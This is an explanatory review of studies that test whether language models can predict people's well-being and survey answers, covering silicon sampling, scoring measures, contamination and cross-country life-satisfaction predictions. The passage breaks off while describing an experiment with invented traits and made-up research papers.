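# Testing language-model judgments about well-being against measured life outcomes

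## What is being tested, and how well-being is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing. People ask them which job to take, whether to leave a partner and where to live. Any answer implies a view about well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have begun to check these views against measured life outcomes: survey answers, choices, and the records of studies that follow the same people through marriages, job losses and moves.

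### Three judgments in one answer

*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, a 2012 survey study by the economists Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, includes a dilemma about an employee whose employer is moving them to a new location and offers a choice of two offices. One office pays 20% less than the employee's present salary and is in a city where many of their friends live. The other pays 10% more and is in a city where they know nobody. The job is the same in both.

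Suppose the employee asks a chatbot, which answers "go where your friends are". That answer could rest on a judgment that people who live near friends on lower pay report greater satisfaction in surveys. It could rest on a judgment that most people in this position would choose to take the pay cut. Or it could rest on a judgment about the causal effect of living in one city rather than the other on this particular employee's well-being.

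The employee presumably wants to know the causal effect, but experiments often test something easier. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) gave six recent models a profile of each survey respondent, meaning a text description of that person's circumstances, and told the models to answer the life-satisfaction question "as that person would most likely answer it". This tests how well a model predicts what people report. A model could pass without being able to predict what anyone would choose, or how a change of job would affect them.

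People don't always choose the option they expect to be better for their well-being. Benjamin and colleagues asked 422 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room to compare an office near their friends with one that paid more. Of these patients, 64% expected to be better off near their friends, but only 52% would choose that office. Some 14% expected to be better off near their friends but would choose the higher pay, while 2% expected to be better off with the higher pay but would choose to be near their friends. The gap was larger among Cornell University students comparing a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night with one that paid $140,000 and allowed 6 hours. Among those who saw a difference in happiness between the two, 52% expected to be happier with more sleep, but only 30% would take that job. A model that recommended the job with more sleep would therefore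 agree with most of these students about happiness, but fewer than a third would choose the job it recommended.

The students who took the money were not necessarily making a mistake. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of their choices, but sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped predict them. Across the whole study, expected well-being and choice agreed 83% of the time, and both were answers about imaginary situations. Part of the gap between them probably comes from asking the same person both questions. When each respondent saw only one, the average difference fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points, and expected well-being in the friends dilemma was among the answers that shifted.

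What people expect or choose can differ from how their lives turn out. *Miserable Migrants?* (Stillman, Gibson and colleagues, 2012) studied a larger version of the office dilemma, using Tongans who entered a lottery for the right to settle in New Zealand. The earned income of those who moved rose by 263% almost at once, and their mental health improved, but their happiness fell. A common explanation for unhappy migrants is that they compare themselves with richer neighbours, and many of these Tongans had left work as nurses, teachers and public servants for jobs as farmhands, janitors and labourers. Everyone in the comparison had applied to go, so a model that correctly judged what these people would choose would have favoured the move and missed the fall in happiness. A model that relied on the usual links between circumstances and reported well-being would have done no better, because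 the study found that those links, in either country, did not predict the changes.

Approval of a model's advice is no substitute for measured outcomes. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the top-voted advice on Reddit. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had participants discuss a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and sycophantic than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring a life outcome, in a randomised trial of 2,302 people in the UK. Three quarters of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o said they followed its advice, but it did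 not improve their well-being. People can therefore like advice and act on it without being measurably better off. This doesn't prove the advice was wrong, since good advice on a small matter may also leave well-being unchanged.

### The claim and the doubt

The claim being tested is that training on large amounts of human text makes a model reliable about what makes lives go well. The argument is that people have written at length about how their jobs, marriages and moves turned out, and a model has learned from far more of these accounts than any friend or counsellor could read. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hope, that a model might infer well-being from free-text reflections and demographic details without a questionnaire.

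Models can pick up such signals. In *Language-based assessments can predict psychological and subjective well-being*, participants described their satisfaction with life in their own words, and GPT-4's estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with their questionnaire scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for autonomy was 0.49. But estimating people's satisfaction from their own account of it is much easier than predicting it from a job offer.

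The case against is that people write what they find worth saying about lives, which may differ from what affects their well-being. For example, public discussion treats education as a mark of success, and three of the four models that Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested tied it strongly to life satisfaction. In the survey data, the link is modest or flat after accounting for income, marital status and occupation. People may also misjudge their own lives in ways that affect both their writing and their survey answers, in which case a model and the measure used to score it would share the same errors.

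### The survey questions

Nearly all the measures are self-reports, in which people describe their own lives or feelings. The most common is life satisfaction. *Core and extended survey modules* (OECD, 2025) recommends that national statistical offices ask: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Answers run from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). The World Values Survey asks nearly the same question in dozens of countries, on a scale from 1 to 10. According to the OECD (2025), 89% of its member countries, which are mostly rich, collect life satisfaction in their official statistics, so there is plenty of data for testing language models.

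A person can be satisfied with life and still worry a lot, so some researchers ask about feelings instead. In experience sampling, they prompt people by phone several times a day to report what they are doing and how they feel. In the day reconstruction method, which costs less, people divide a day into episodes, such as breakfast or walking the dog, and rate their feelings in each. The OECD's question for large surveys is cheaper still. It asks how much of yesterday a person felt happy, worried, calm or sad, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time). One day is a small sample of a person's life, and the OECD considers these questions unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people.

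Surveys measure meaning by asking people how far they feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile", again from 0 to 10. The OECD tells interviewers that the question is about whether people's activities serve goals they personally value, not whether life is worth living.

Researchers estimate the test-retest reliability of well-being questions by asking the same people the same question twice, when little in their lives has changed, and correlating the two sets of answers. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, reports a reliability of 0.62 for a single life-satisfaction question that people answered twice in a one-hour interview. Long-running panel studies, which separate lasting differences between people from passing noise, give estimates of about 0.67 and 0.75. Roughly a quarter to two fifths of the variation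 in answers is therefore noise. Test-retest reliability suits measures of momentary feelings less well, because a person who is cheerful at noon and gloomy at four may have reported accurately both times.

Reliability only shows that a question gets similar answers when asked twice. It is harder to show that the answers measure what they are meant to, and Lucas points out that there is no gold standard to check them against, as there would be for height. The evidence is indirect, such as findings that low life satisfaction predicts suicidal behaviour and low job satisfaction predicts quitting.

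### What the answers might be evidence of

Philosophers disagree about what well-being is, and which measure seems right depends on the view one takes. Hedonists hold that a life goes well for someone to the extent that it contains pleasant experiences and lacks unpleasant ones. People's reports of how they feel in the moment come closest to measuring that.

Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not it brings pleasure. Choices are the natural evidence on this view, although people sometimes choose without knowing what they are getting.

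Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge or health, are good for a person even if the person doesn't enjoy or want them. According to Lucas, well-being researchers usually reply that any such list would be controversial and that people weight its items differently.

Life satisfaction does not fit neatly into any of these theories. It is a person's own judgment of their life, which they may base on pleasures, ambitions or friends. An objective-list theorist will say that someone can be highly satisfied with a life that lacks important goods.

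### Who is compared with whom

Cross-sectional data come from surveying many people at about the same time. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used such data from 64,000 World Values Survey respondents in 64 countries. The data show that people with higher incomes report greater satisfaction, but not how much of this difference is due to income. Good health, for example, may raise both earnings and satisfaction.

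A panel study questions the same people repeatedly over years, so a researcher can compare someone's answers before and after a divorce or a move. The comparison controls for traits that stay fixed, such as a sunny temperament, but not for other changes in the person's life. If someone moves to a new city because a relationship has ended, a fall in satisfaction afterwards may be due to the break-up rather than the move.

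In experimental data, chance decides who gets what. The Tongan lottery counts as a natural experiment because a ballot held for reasons unrelated to research picked winners at random, at odds of about one in ten. Stillman and colleagues surveyed 101 households that had moved and 124 whose ballots had failed. The unsuccessful applicants' outcomes serve as an estimate of how the migrants would have fared had they stayed. The team also surveyed 29 households that had won but were still in Tonga, because without them the groups being compared would no longer have been formed by chance alone.

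The result depended on the comparison. Migrants looking back rated their welfare as higher than before the move, but it had not changed relative to that of the unsuccessful applicants. Earlier studies had often compared immigrants with people born in the destination country, and Stillman and colleagues object that this does not show how migration affected the immigrants. Similarly, a good score on cross-sectional data is evidence that a language model can predict who reports being satisfied, but only weak evidence that it can predict the effect of a move or a pay rise.

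### Scoring a prediction

Suppose five people report life satisfaction of 3, 6, 8, 8 and 10, and a model that has seen their profiles predicts 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8.

Correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the reports. Here it is 0.86, which looks excellent. Mean absolute error is the average size of the misses in scale points, whatever their direction. The misses are 4, 1, 0, 0 and 2, so the mean absolute error is 1.4. R² compares the squared misses with those of someone who gives everyone the average, which is 7. The model's squared misses add up to 21 and those of the constant guess to 28, so R² = 1 − 21/28 = 0.25. (Some studies use the same symbol for the squared correlation, which here would be 0.74.)

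| Predictions | Correlation | Mean absolute error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 | 0.86 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 0.86 | 2.8 | −0.71 |
| 7 for everyone | undefined | 2.0 | 0 |

The second row subtracts three points from every prediction. The correlation stays the same, but the other two measures get much worse, and a negative R² means that the model does worse than the constant guess. In the first row, the order is nearly right, but the predictions cluster between 7 and 8 while people's answers range from 3 to 10. This tendency of model answers to vary less than human ones is called compression, and correlation alone would not show it. A prediction's skill is how much it improves on a very simple rule such as the constant guess. Without that comparison, a mean absolute error is hard to interpret, because most people's answers are fairly close to the average.

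In real data the differences are small. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found a mean absolute error of 1.37 points for an ordinary statistical regression and 1.57 to 1.80 points for four language models. Newer models have since replaced all four.

No predictor could reach an R² of 1 on such answers, because they are partly noise. If the noise is random, a reliability of 0.62 to 0.75 limits R² to the same range, even for a predictor that knew each person's underlying satisfaction exactly. The highest possible correlation is the square root of the reliability, or about 0.79 to 0.87. Lucas cites a meta-analysis in which people's reports of their own well-being correlated at 0.42 on average with reports by informants who knew them, well below that limit. This correlation is a better benchmark for a model than 1, but a rough one, because informants know the person while the model has only a profile,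 and informants' ratings are also noisy.

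## Model-generated respondents in opinion surveys and experiments

Most of the evidence on using language models in place of survey respondents concerns politics rather than well-being. Studies of well-being use the same method, called silicon sampling, in which a model answers survey questions as particular people would. Results on votes and opinions therefore give some idea of what to expect for well-being.

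### Making and scoring a silicon sample

To create a silicon sample, a researcher first writes a profile of each real respondent from their answers to background questions, such as age, income and political party. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method with first-person profiles: "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican." *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (Li and Ji, 2026) used longer profiles. One covers a 39-year-old American man's schooling, politics, view of what climate scientists think and household appliances, including his vacuum cleaner.

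The researcher then adds a question. A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next, so one way to get an answer is to read those probabilities. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They ended each profile with words such as "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded how probable each candidate's name was as the next word.

The alternative is to let the model write an answer, drawn at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% for everyone with a certain profile, random draws would produce about 70% yes answers. At a temperature of zero, which Li and Ji used, the model would nearly always write "yes". Differences in answers between people with the same profile would disappear, which is one way compression can arise.

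Repeating this for every respondent gives an estimate for the whole population:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | profile) × P(profile)

The survey supplies the share of people with each profile, and the model estimates how likely people with that profile are to give a particular answer. Argyle and colleagues used this method because GPT-3 learned from internet text, and internet users are not a representative sample of Americans. Taking profiles from a representative survey corrects the mix of people, but not any errors the model makes about how people with a given profile would answer.

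The researcher scores the sample by comparing it with the human answers. Suppose ten people say whether the government should spend less, the same or more, and they split 3, 4 and 3, while their simulated counterparts split 1, 8 and 1. The average answer is the same, but turning one distribution into the other means moving four of the ten answers by one step each, so the earth mover's distance between them is 0.4 steps per person. The distributions can match even when the model assigns the wrong answers to individual people, so some researchers also count how often a simulated answer agrees with the real person's. Others check whether answers correlate in the same way, for example whether conservatives oppose spending as strongly in the silicon sample as in the survey.

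### The record on votes and opinions

Argyle and colleagues took their profiles from three rounds of the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters.

| Election | Republican share in the survey | Republican share from GPT-3 | Agreement person by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% |

GPT-3 did well on both individual agreement and the overall share, although the year with the best individual agreement also had the largest error in the overall share. But the profiles included party and ideology, which make most votes easy to guess. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans. Among independents it was 59%, 62% and 53% in the three elections, while random guessing between two candidates would give about 50%.

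In a harder test, GPT-3 had to reproduce the links between a dozen attitudes, habits and demographic traits. It came close, but as *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) points out, it predicted each answer from the same person's answers to all the other questions. For that paper, models also answered a US census survey, and a statistical test distinguished their answers from real ones with very high accuracy.

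Models can also answer opinion questions without a respondent profile. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) assembled 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and found that some models trained on human feedback expressed only the dominant view of certain groups. One OpenAI model gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%. Someone who asks a chatbot for life advice in a sentence or two says little about themselves, so the answer may be closer to the model's default view than to the range of views among people like them.

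Political scientists who repeated the election exercise with ChatGPT in 2023 asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly each respondent felt towards groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants. The average ratings were fairly close to the human ones, but the individual ratings often varied less than people's did. When the researchers estimated how the ratings depended on age, income, party and other traits, 48% of the estimates differed significantly from those based on human answers, and about a third of these had the opposite sign. The same prompt also gave different results in July than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model.

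More recent tests have found similar problems. In a test by the pollster G. Elliott Morris and the survey company Verasight, summarised in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), several models missed the real figures for approval of Donald Trump and voting intention by 4 to 23 percentage points. The average error was about 8 points for the main demographic groups and reached 15 points for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump. For a follow-up, *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff invited other researchers to submit questions, which they put to 2,000 US adults and a matched silicon sample. The silicon sample failed to reproduce the human patterns on both political and non-political topics. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but academic researchers reached a similar one. In *Inference, Memory,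 or Stereotypes?* (2026), Shor, Kennedy and Austin tested 18 models against a large US election survey and found big differences between models, weak results for subgroups and severe sensitivity to prompt wording.

### How much a profile adds

One explanation for these failures is that a model can't learn much about a person from a few demographic facts. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an automated interviewer to talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories, families, work and views. Given a person's whole transcript, the model answered questions as that person from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, to provide a realistic ceiling for the model's accuracy. They repeated their own answers 81% of the time,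 and the model matched them 69% of the time, or 85% as often.

A 2026 revision of the study used Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and added some simple comparisons.

| Basis for the prediction | Agreement with the person's answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

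Given only a demographic profile, one of the strongest models available was barely more accurate than giving everybody the most common answer. Adding the interview raised agreement by nine points. Some of that gain came from looking up answers, since the transcripts stated the answer to about one question in ten. For about another four in ten, the transcripts contained clues from which the model could infer the answer. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

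Park and colleagues found that interviews worked better than other survey answers in the part of the questionnaire covering religion, class and well-being, while survey answers worked better for attitudes. This suggests that for questions about well-being, a model depends heavily on what people say about themselves. But even detailed information about a person doesn't guarantee a faithful copy. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a newer study in which "digital twins", models set up to answer as specific individuals, did not replicate those individuals' views.

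A model can also match people's answers often without being skilled at predicting them. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, a Brazilian magazine article, describes a 2026 experiment in which 27 models predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults would say they'd react to social media posts. The models were right 70.7% of the time on average, but always guessing the most common reaction would have been right 79.3% of the time. The researchers then reduced the task to likes and dislikes and weighted accuracy on each equally. The best models scored about 65.5%, where chance is 50%, so they had some skill, though much less than the 70.7% average suggests.

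Park and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict people's choices. Participants played five economic games for real money, making decisions such as how much to share with a stranger. No prompted version of the model predicted the choices more accurately than the average choice did, and adding interviews did not help. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that would earn the most money. A model that accurately predicts what people say about their values may therefore be poor at predicting what they do when it costs them money.

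### Predicting how an intervention changes the answers

A model can describe people's answers well and still be wrong about what would change them. Suppose support for a policy averages 60 out of 100 in a control group and 62 among people who have read a message in its favour, so the message has a causal effect of 2 points. A model that predicts 60 and 66 is close to both averages, but it predicts an effect of 6 points, three times the actual effect. Another model that predicts 50 and 52 gets the effect right, even though both predictions are ten points too low.

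The most encouraging evidence on predicting experimental effects comes from Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. In such experiments, people might read a text or watch a short video and then give their opinions, which researchers compare with those of a control group. GPT-4 simulated participants' answers in each condition, and the difference between conditions was its predicted effect. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as good as human experts' forecasts.

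Correlation does not measure whether predicted effects are the right size, however. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a German newspaper report on the version of the study published in *Nature* in July 2026, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the actual ones. Human forecasters overestimated the effects in the same way. GPT-4 was also considerably less accurate on a further 15 large studies that included field experiments, which test interventions in everyday settings.

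Park and colleagues found even greater exaggeration in five experiments, on subjects such as how people assign blame. When simulated respondents were based on demographic profiles, the typical simulated effect was 8.2 times as large as the real one. When they were based on interviews and survey answers, it was 4.9 times as large. The correlation between simulated and real effects was still 0.92, but five experiments are too few to draw a firm conclusion from this.

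Li and Ji measured both kinds of accuracy in the same simulations. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate-related interventions or none. For example, some participants learned how many climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and others wrote a letter to a future generation. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and a task in which participants could work to have up to eight trees planted.

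Three models predicted people's answers almost as well as an ordinary statistical regression, with errors about 7% larger. When they predicted the effects of the interventions, their errors were about twice as large as the regression's, at roughly 9 points against 4.3 on a 100-point scale. Only the regression had human answers to learn from, but that was true in both comparisons, so it doesn't explain why the models did so much worse on effects.

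Describing people's answers more accurately did not reliably lead to better estimates of effects. Adding the real answers of six similar people to the prompt substantially improved one model's ranking of countries, but it raised another model's average error for the effect on tree planting from 8.4 points to 44.2. For the GPT model, errors in describing answers correlated only weakly across countries with errors in predicting effects (0.11 to 0.22), so a researcher who checked only the descriptions could not have told where the predicted effects were wrong.

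Part of the trouble is that the models expected people to act on their beliefs. Among the human participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of just 0.11 with planting trees. In the GPT simulations it was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason from a person's values to their actions. (Oddly, that prompt also cut the error on effects by a third or more, so the mistaken link cannot be the whole story.)

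The models also did worse on interventions that work through an inner experience. For exercises such as writing to a future generation, GPT overestimated the effect on belief by 10 points on average, compared with 3.3 points for messages about group norms. Li and Ji suggest that the text of such an exercise leaves out what participants draw from their own lives. If they are right, models will probably also have trouble predicting well-being, because a job offer states the salary and the city but not how it would feel to live there alone.

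Li and Ji tested only small models that were already dated in 2026, and only on climate questions. Newer models may do better, but Claude Opus 5.5 produced the exaggerated effects in the revised study by Park and colleagues. When given demographic profiles, it also compressed the spread of answers more than the older GPT-4o did. Training on responses from human experiments may help more than general improvements in models. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments and improved their predictions for studies outside the training data.

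The results of Hewitt and colleagues and of Li and Ji are compatible, because a model can rank messages by persuasiveness and still badly misjudge the size of each one's effect. The ranking is enough for some advice, such as choosing between two jobs that differ only in location. If the better location comes with 20% less pay, the size of the gain in satisfaction matters a great deal, because it has to be worth the lost money. The good rankings also come mostly from experiments in which Americans responded to a short text or video. Jacy Anthis, a researcher quoted in Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects* (2025), warns that models generalise poorly to new settings. They may therefore be less accurate about the effects of moving to another city, which is very different from reading a message about one.

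Researchers can use these predictions more cautiously. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) proposes combining them with data from human participants, so that the predictions make an estimate more precise without replacing the people. An individual asking a model for advice has no such data to correct its answer.

### Contamination and how to guard against it

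A model may predict a study's results because it has already been exposed to them, a problem called contamination. *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* states that neither the procedure nor the training data should include results from the experiment under test, but concedes that this is hard to enforce when another organisation has trained the model on an enormous amount of text. Contamination mainly casts doubt on successful predictions, because a model that fails to predict published results has failed despite any help it got from them.

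Researchers can use unpublished results to guard against a model reciting findings it has already seen. Hewitt and colleagues checked GPT-4's predictions separately on unpublished experiments and found that accuracy remained high, which is good evidence that the model was not reciting findings. It could still have drawn on published studies of similar messages, but that is a legitimate way to make a prediction, and human experts do the same.

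Researchers can also test a model on data collected after its training text ends. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have included the 2020 election survey, and the model's agreement with individual respondents was slightly higher that year than in earlier survey years. This rules out memorised answers, but it does not show that the model would stay accurate if voting patterns changed, because most Republicans and Democrats voted for their own party in 2020 as they had before. Once the data are public, developers may train later models on them, so the same survey may not be a valid test of a model released today.

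The third option is to invent the variables, so that no answers exist yet. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes a study by Monsa, Zohar and Arzy that did this with personality questionnaires. GPT-4 wrote one questionnaire from the DSM-5, the manual psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, and another from an astrology textbook. It then predicted the average answer to each question before 600 people filled them in. The predictions correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for the psychiatric questionnaire and 0.85 for the astrological one. GPT-4 could not have memorized these averages, but predicting them is easier than predicting each person's answers.

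### From what people say to what is good for them

The astrological questionnaire was easier to predict but was a worse measure, because answers to questions that were supposed to concern the same trait agreed less with one another. The researchers caution that a model's success in predicting average answers does not show that a questionnaire measures differences in personality.

Life-satisfaction questions have much more evidence behind them than astrology does, but in both cases a model can predict people's answers without those answers being right. A silicon sample that perfectly reproduced the Denver patients' answers about the two offices would show only that the model can predict what such patients say, and the patients may be wrong about where they would be better off.

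Using simulated survey answers to give advice assumes that people's reports and predictions of their own well-being are a good guide to how well their lives go. Closer agreement between the model and the survey cannot support this assumption, because the model would match mistaken answers just as closely. The assumption could also hold for only some questions. For example, people might know whether they are lonely now but misjudge how lonely they would be after a move.

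## Predicting life satisfaction in more than sixty countries

Two large studies have tested silicon sampling on life satisfaction, using answers that the World Values Survey collected between 2017 and 2022. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) asked four models to predict the answers of 64,000 people in 64 countries. In September 2026, Nattavudh Powdthavee, an economist who worked on that study, gave six newer models a similar task for *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, using a sample of 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories.

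The models predicted the general patterns correctly, such as lower satisfaction among people who were poor, ill or out of work. They were less accurate about how much each circumstance matters, which someone weighing a pay cut against a move would need to know.

### From survey answers to a prediction

Pataranutaporn and colleagues drew 1,000 people at random from each country and turned up to 46 of each person's survey answers into a text profile. A profile might describe a Brazilian woman aged 25 to 34 with a secondary education, a full-time job and good health, who rates her freedom over her own life at 7 out of 10. Profiles also included details such as whether the person had gone without food or medicine, how much they trusted the police and how important God was to them. The researchers followed each profile with the question "Overall, how satisfied is this person with their life nowadays?",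 to be answered with a number from 0 to 10.

The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They ran at a temperature of zero.

The scale in the prompt included 0, while the survey's starts at 1. This probably made little difference, because no model predicted a 0. Powdthavee's later study used the survey's question and its scale from 1 to 10.

### Errors compared with a constant guess

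For comparison, the researchers used a regression, a formula that adds up a separate contribution for each characteristic. They fitted it to the answers of four fifths of the respondents, then tested both it and the language models on the remaining fifth. The regression's predictions were off by 1.37 points on average, compared with 1.57 for LLaMA and GPT and 1.80 for Gemma. Claude's average error was between 1.57 and 1.80. The preprint, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, has the same figures.

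The preprint also allows an estimate of how a constant guess would do. People's answers averaged 7.0 and had a standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from their average, of 2.28. If answers followed a bell curve, the average miss of a constant guess would be about 0.8 times the standard deviation:

2.28 × √(2/π) ≈ 1.8

Guessing 7 for everyone would therefore miss by about 1.8 points. This is an estimate, because real answers bunch towards the top of the scale. If it is roughly right, the regression cut that error by a quarter, the two best language models cut it by about a seventh, and Gemma barely reduced it.

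Part of Gemma's error came from predicting too low overall. Its predictions averaged 6.0, one point below people's average answer, while GPT's and LLaMA's averages were within a tenth of a point of the true average. A regression avoids this error because fitting it to real answers sets its average at the right level. Adding a point to all of Gemma's predictions would probably have helped, but knowing to do that requires survey data.

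The regression was a weak baseline, so a language model that falls short of it has failed to match a fairly crude tool. Happier Lives Institute's *Human wellbeing and machine learning* (2022), a summary of research on more than a million survey respondents, reports that standard regressions explain "surprisingly little" of the variation in well-being.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues stress how much less accurate the models were than the regression. The largest gap in average error was 0.43 points, which they compare to the effect of unemployment or marriage on life satisfaction. But a gap in average error is a different kind of quantity from the effect of losing a job, and a model with a larger error could still estimate that effect correctly. The gap was also only 0.20 points for GPT and LLaMA.

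All the predictors did worst on people near the ends of the scale, especially those who had answered 4 or less, partly because a predictor that puts nearly everyone between 6 and 8 will miss badly when someone answers 2. The language models had this weakness more strongly than the regression did. A chatbot that assumes a user is about as satisfied as most people will be most wrong about the least satisfied users.

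### The weight of each circumstance

To find out how the models made their predictions, Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran the same regression five times, once on people's answers and once on each model's predictions. A regression assigns each characteristic a coefficient. The coefficient for unemployment, for example, is the average difference in satisfaction between unemployed people and full-time workers who are alike in everything else the regression includes. If a model has learned how unemployment and satisfaction are related, its predictions should yield about the same coefficient as people's answers.

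| Characteristic | People's answers | Models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Lower satisfaction | Lower, by too much |
| Poor health | Lower satisfaction | Lower, by too much |
| Higher income | Steep rise | Rise too shallow |
| Greater perceived freedom | Strong rise | Rise too shallow |
| More education | Little or no rise | Strong rise |
| Placing more importance on democracy | Weak link | Link too strong |

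According to the preprint, Claude was an exception and did not predict the strong rise with education. The published article omits this and attributes the error to language models in general. The versions otherwise differ mainly in tone. The preprint introduces language models as a promising, low-cost alternative to surveys, while the published article concludes from the same errors that they are not a valid substitute for asking people.

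Both versions attribute the wrong weights to what people write about. People in Western countries treat education as a mark of success and often write about the misery of unemployment, and perhaps less directly about how much control they have over their lives. This explanation is reasonable, but the coefficients can't confirm it. Confirming it would require measuring how often the training text connects each circumstance with a good life and checking whether the models' errors follow the same pattern.

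The error on income also depended on where people lived. Satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries than in more developed ones, presumably because extra money matters more to people who have less. All four models predicted nearly the same slope in both groups of countries, so they underestimated it in less developed countries and overestimated it in more developed ones.

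### Differences between countries

Each profile named the person's country, but this had little influence on the predictions. Reported satisfaction, adjusted for individual characteristics, was 2.1 points lower in the least satisfied country than in the United States and 1.0 point higher in the most satisfied. The predicted differences mostly stayed within half a point, and within 0.2 for LLaMA.

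Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians report higher satisfaction than expected from their circumstances, and earlier research has found the same across Latin America. The models predicted no such advantage, and in some cases a small disadvantage. They also placed Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe only slightly below average, although these countries had the lowest adjusted scores in the survey.

The published counts of people's answers give an idea of how much this reduces accuracy. The World Values Survey's *Satisfaction with your life (Q49)* (2023) lists how many Iraqis gave each answer, and the survey has similar lists for Malaysia, Greece and Australia. The errors below come from simple arithmetic on those counts.

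| Country | Average answer | Average miss if guessing 7 | Best single guess | Average miss with that guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 7.5 | 1.47 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Malaysia | 7.0 | 1.34 | 7 | 1.34 |
| Greece | 6.2 | 1.62 | 7 | 1.62 |
| Iraq | 4.5 | 2.89 | 4 | 1.35 |

In Iraq, guessing 4 instead of 7 for everyone cuts the average error by more than half. In three of the four countries, guessing one well-chosen number for everyone gives a smaller average error than the best language models had across the whole sample. Four countries are too few to represent all 64, so this isn't a proper comparison, but it suggests that a model could become much more accurate just by using each country's typical answer.

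Iraq may be a special case, however. Powdthavee found that income and life satisfaction had nearly identical values for many Iraqi respondents, which looks more like a data error than a real pattern, and no model should be expected to predict it. Some of the other differences between countries may reflect how people use rating scales rather than how well their lives are going, although Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that the differences are real because they recur across surveys.

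The models' errors tended to be larger in countries with less internet access, lower incomes and more inequality. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this to training text that comes mostly from rich, English-speaking countries. Another possible reason is that poorer people's answers vary more, as Powdthavee's study confirms, which makes them harder for anyone to predict. The models also predicted that income matters equally in countries as different as Ethiopia and the Netherlands. This is better evidence for the training-text explanation, because wider variation among the poor would not explain it.

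### An experiment with invented variables

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on similarity of wording. If a model's training text linked one characteristic to a satisfying life, the model might predict the same for any characteristic that sounded similar. To test this, they invented characteristics that nobody has, so the training text could not have included anything about their effects.

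The researchers wrote four series of seven short descriptions, each moving gradually from one idea to another. One series starts with listening to unicorn voices, followed by hearing messages from mythical beings, detecting whispers from fairy friends, sensing the secrets of legendary beings, befriending creatures that speak riddles and keeping an ancient dragon as a pet, and ends with having a dinosaur companion. To order the descriptions, the researchers used an OpenAI model that measures how close two texts are in meaning.

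They then had o3, another OpenAI model, write fake research papers about the two ends of each series. The papers linked one end to higher life satisfaction and the other to lower, each by 0.3 standard deviations, or about 0.7 points on the survey's scale. None of the papers covered the five descriptions in between.

The four models received these papers along with profiles of real survey respondents. Each profile contained one extra phrase, such as a mention of a dinosaur companion. If a model applied only what the papers reported, its predictions would change only at the two ends of the series.

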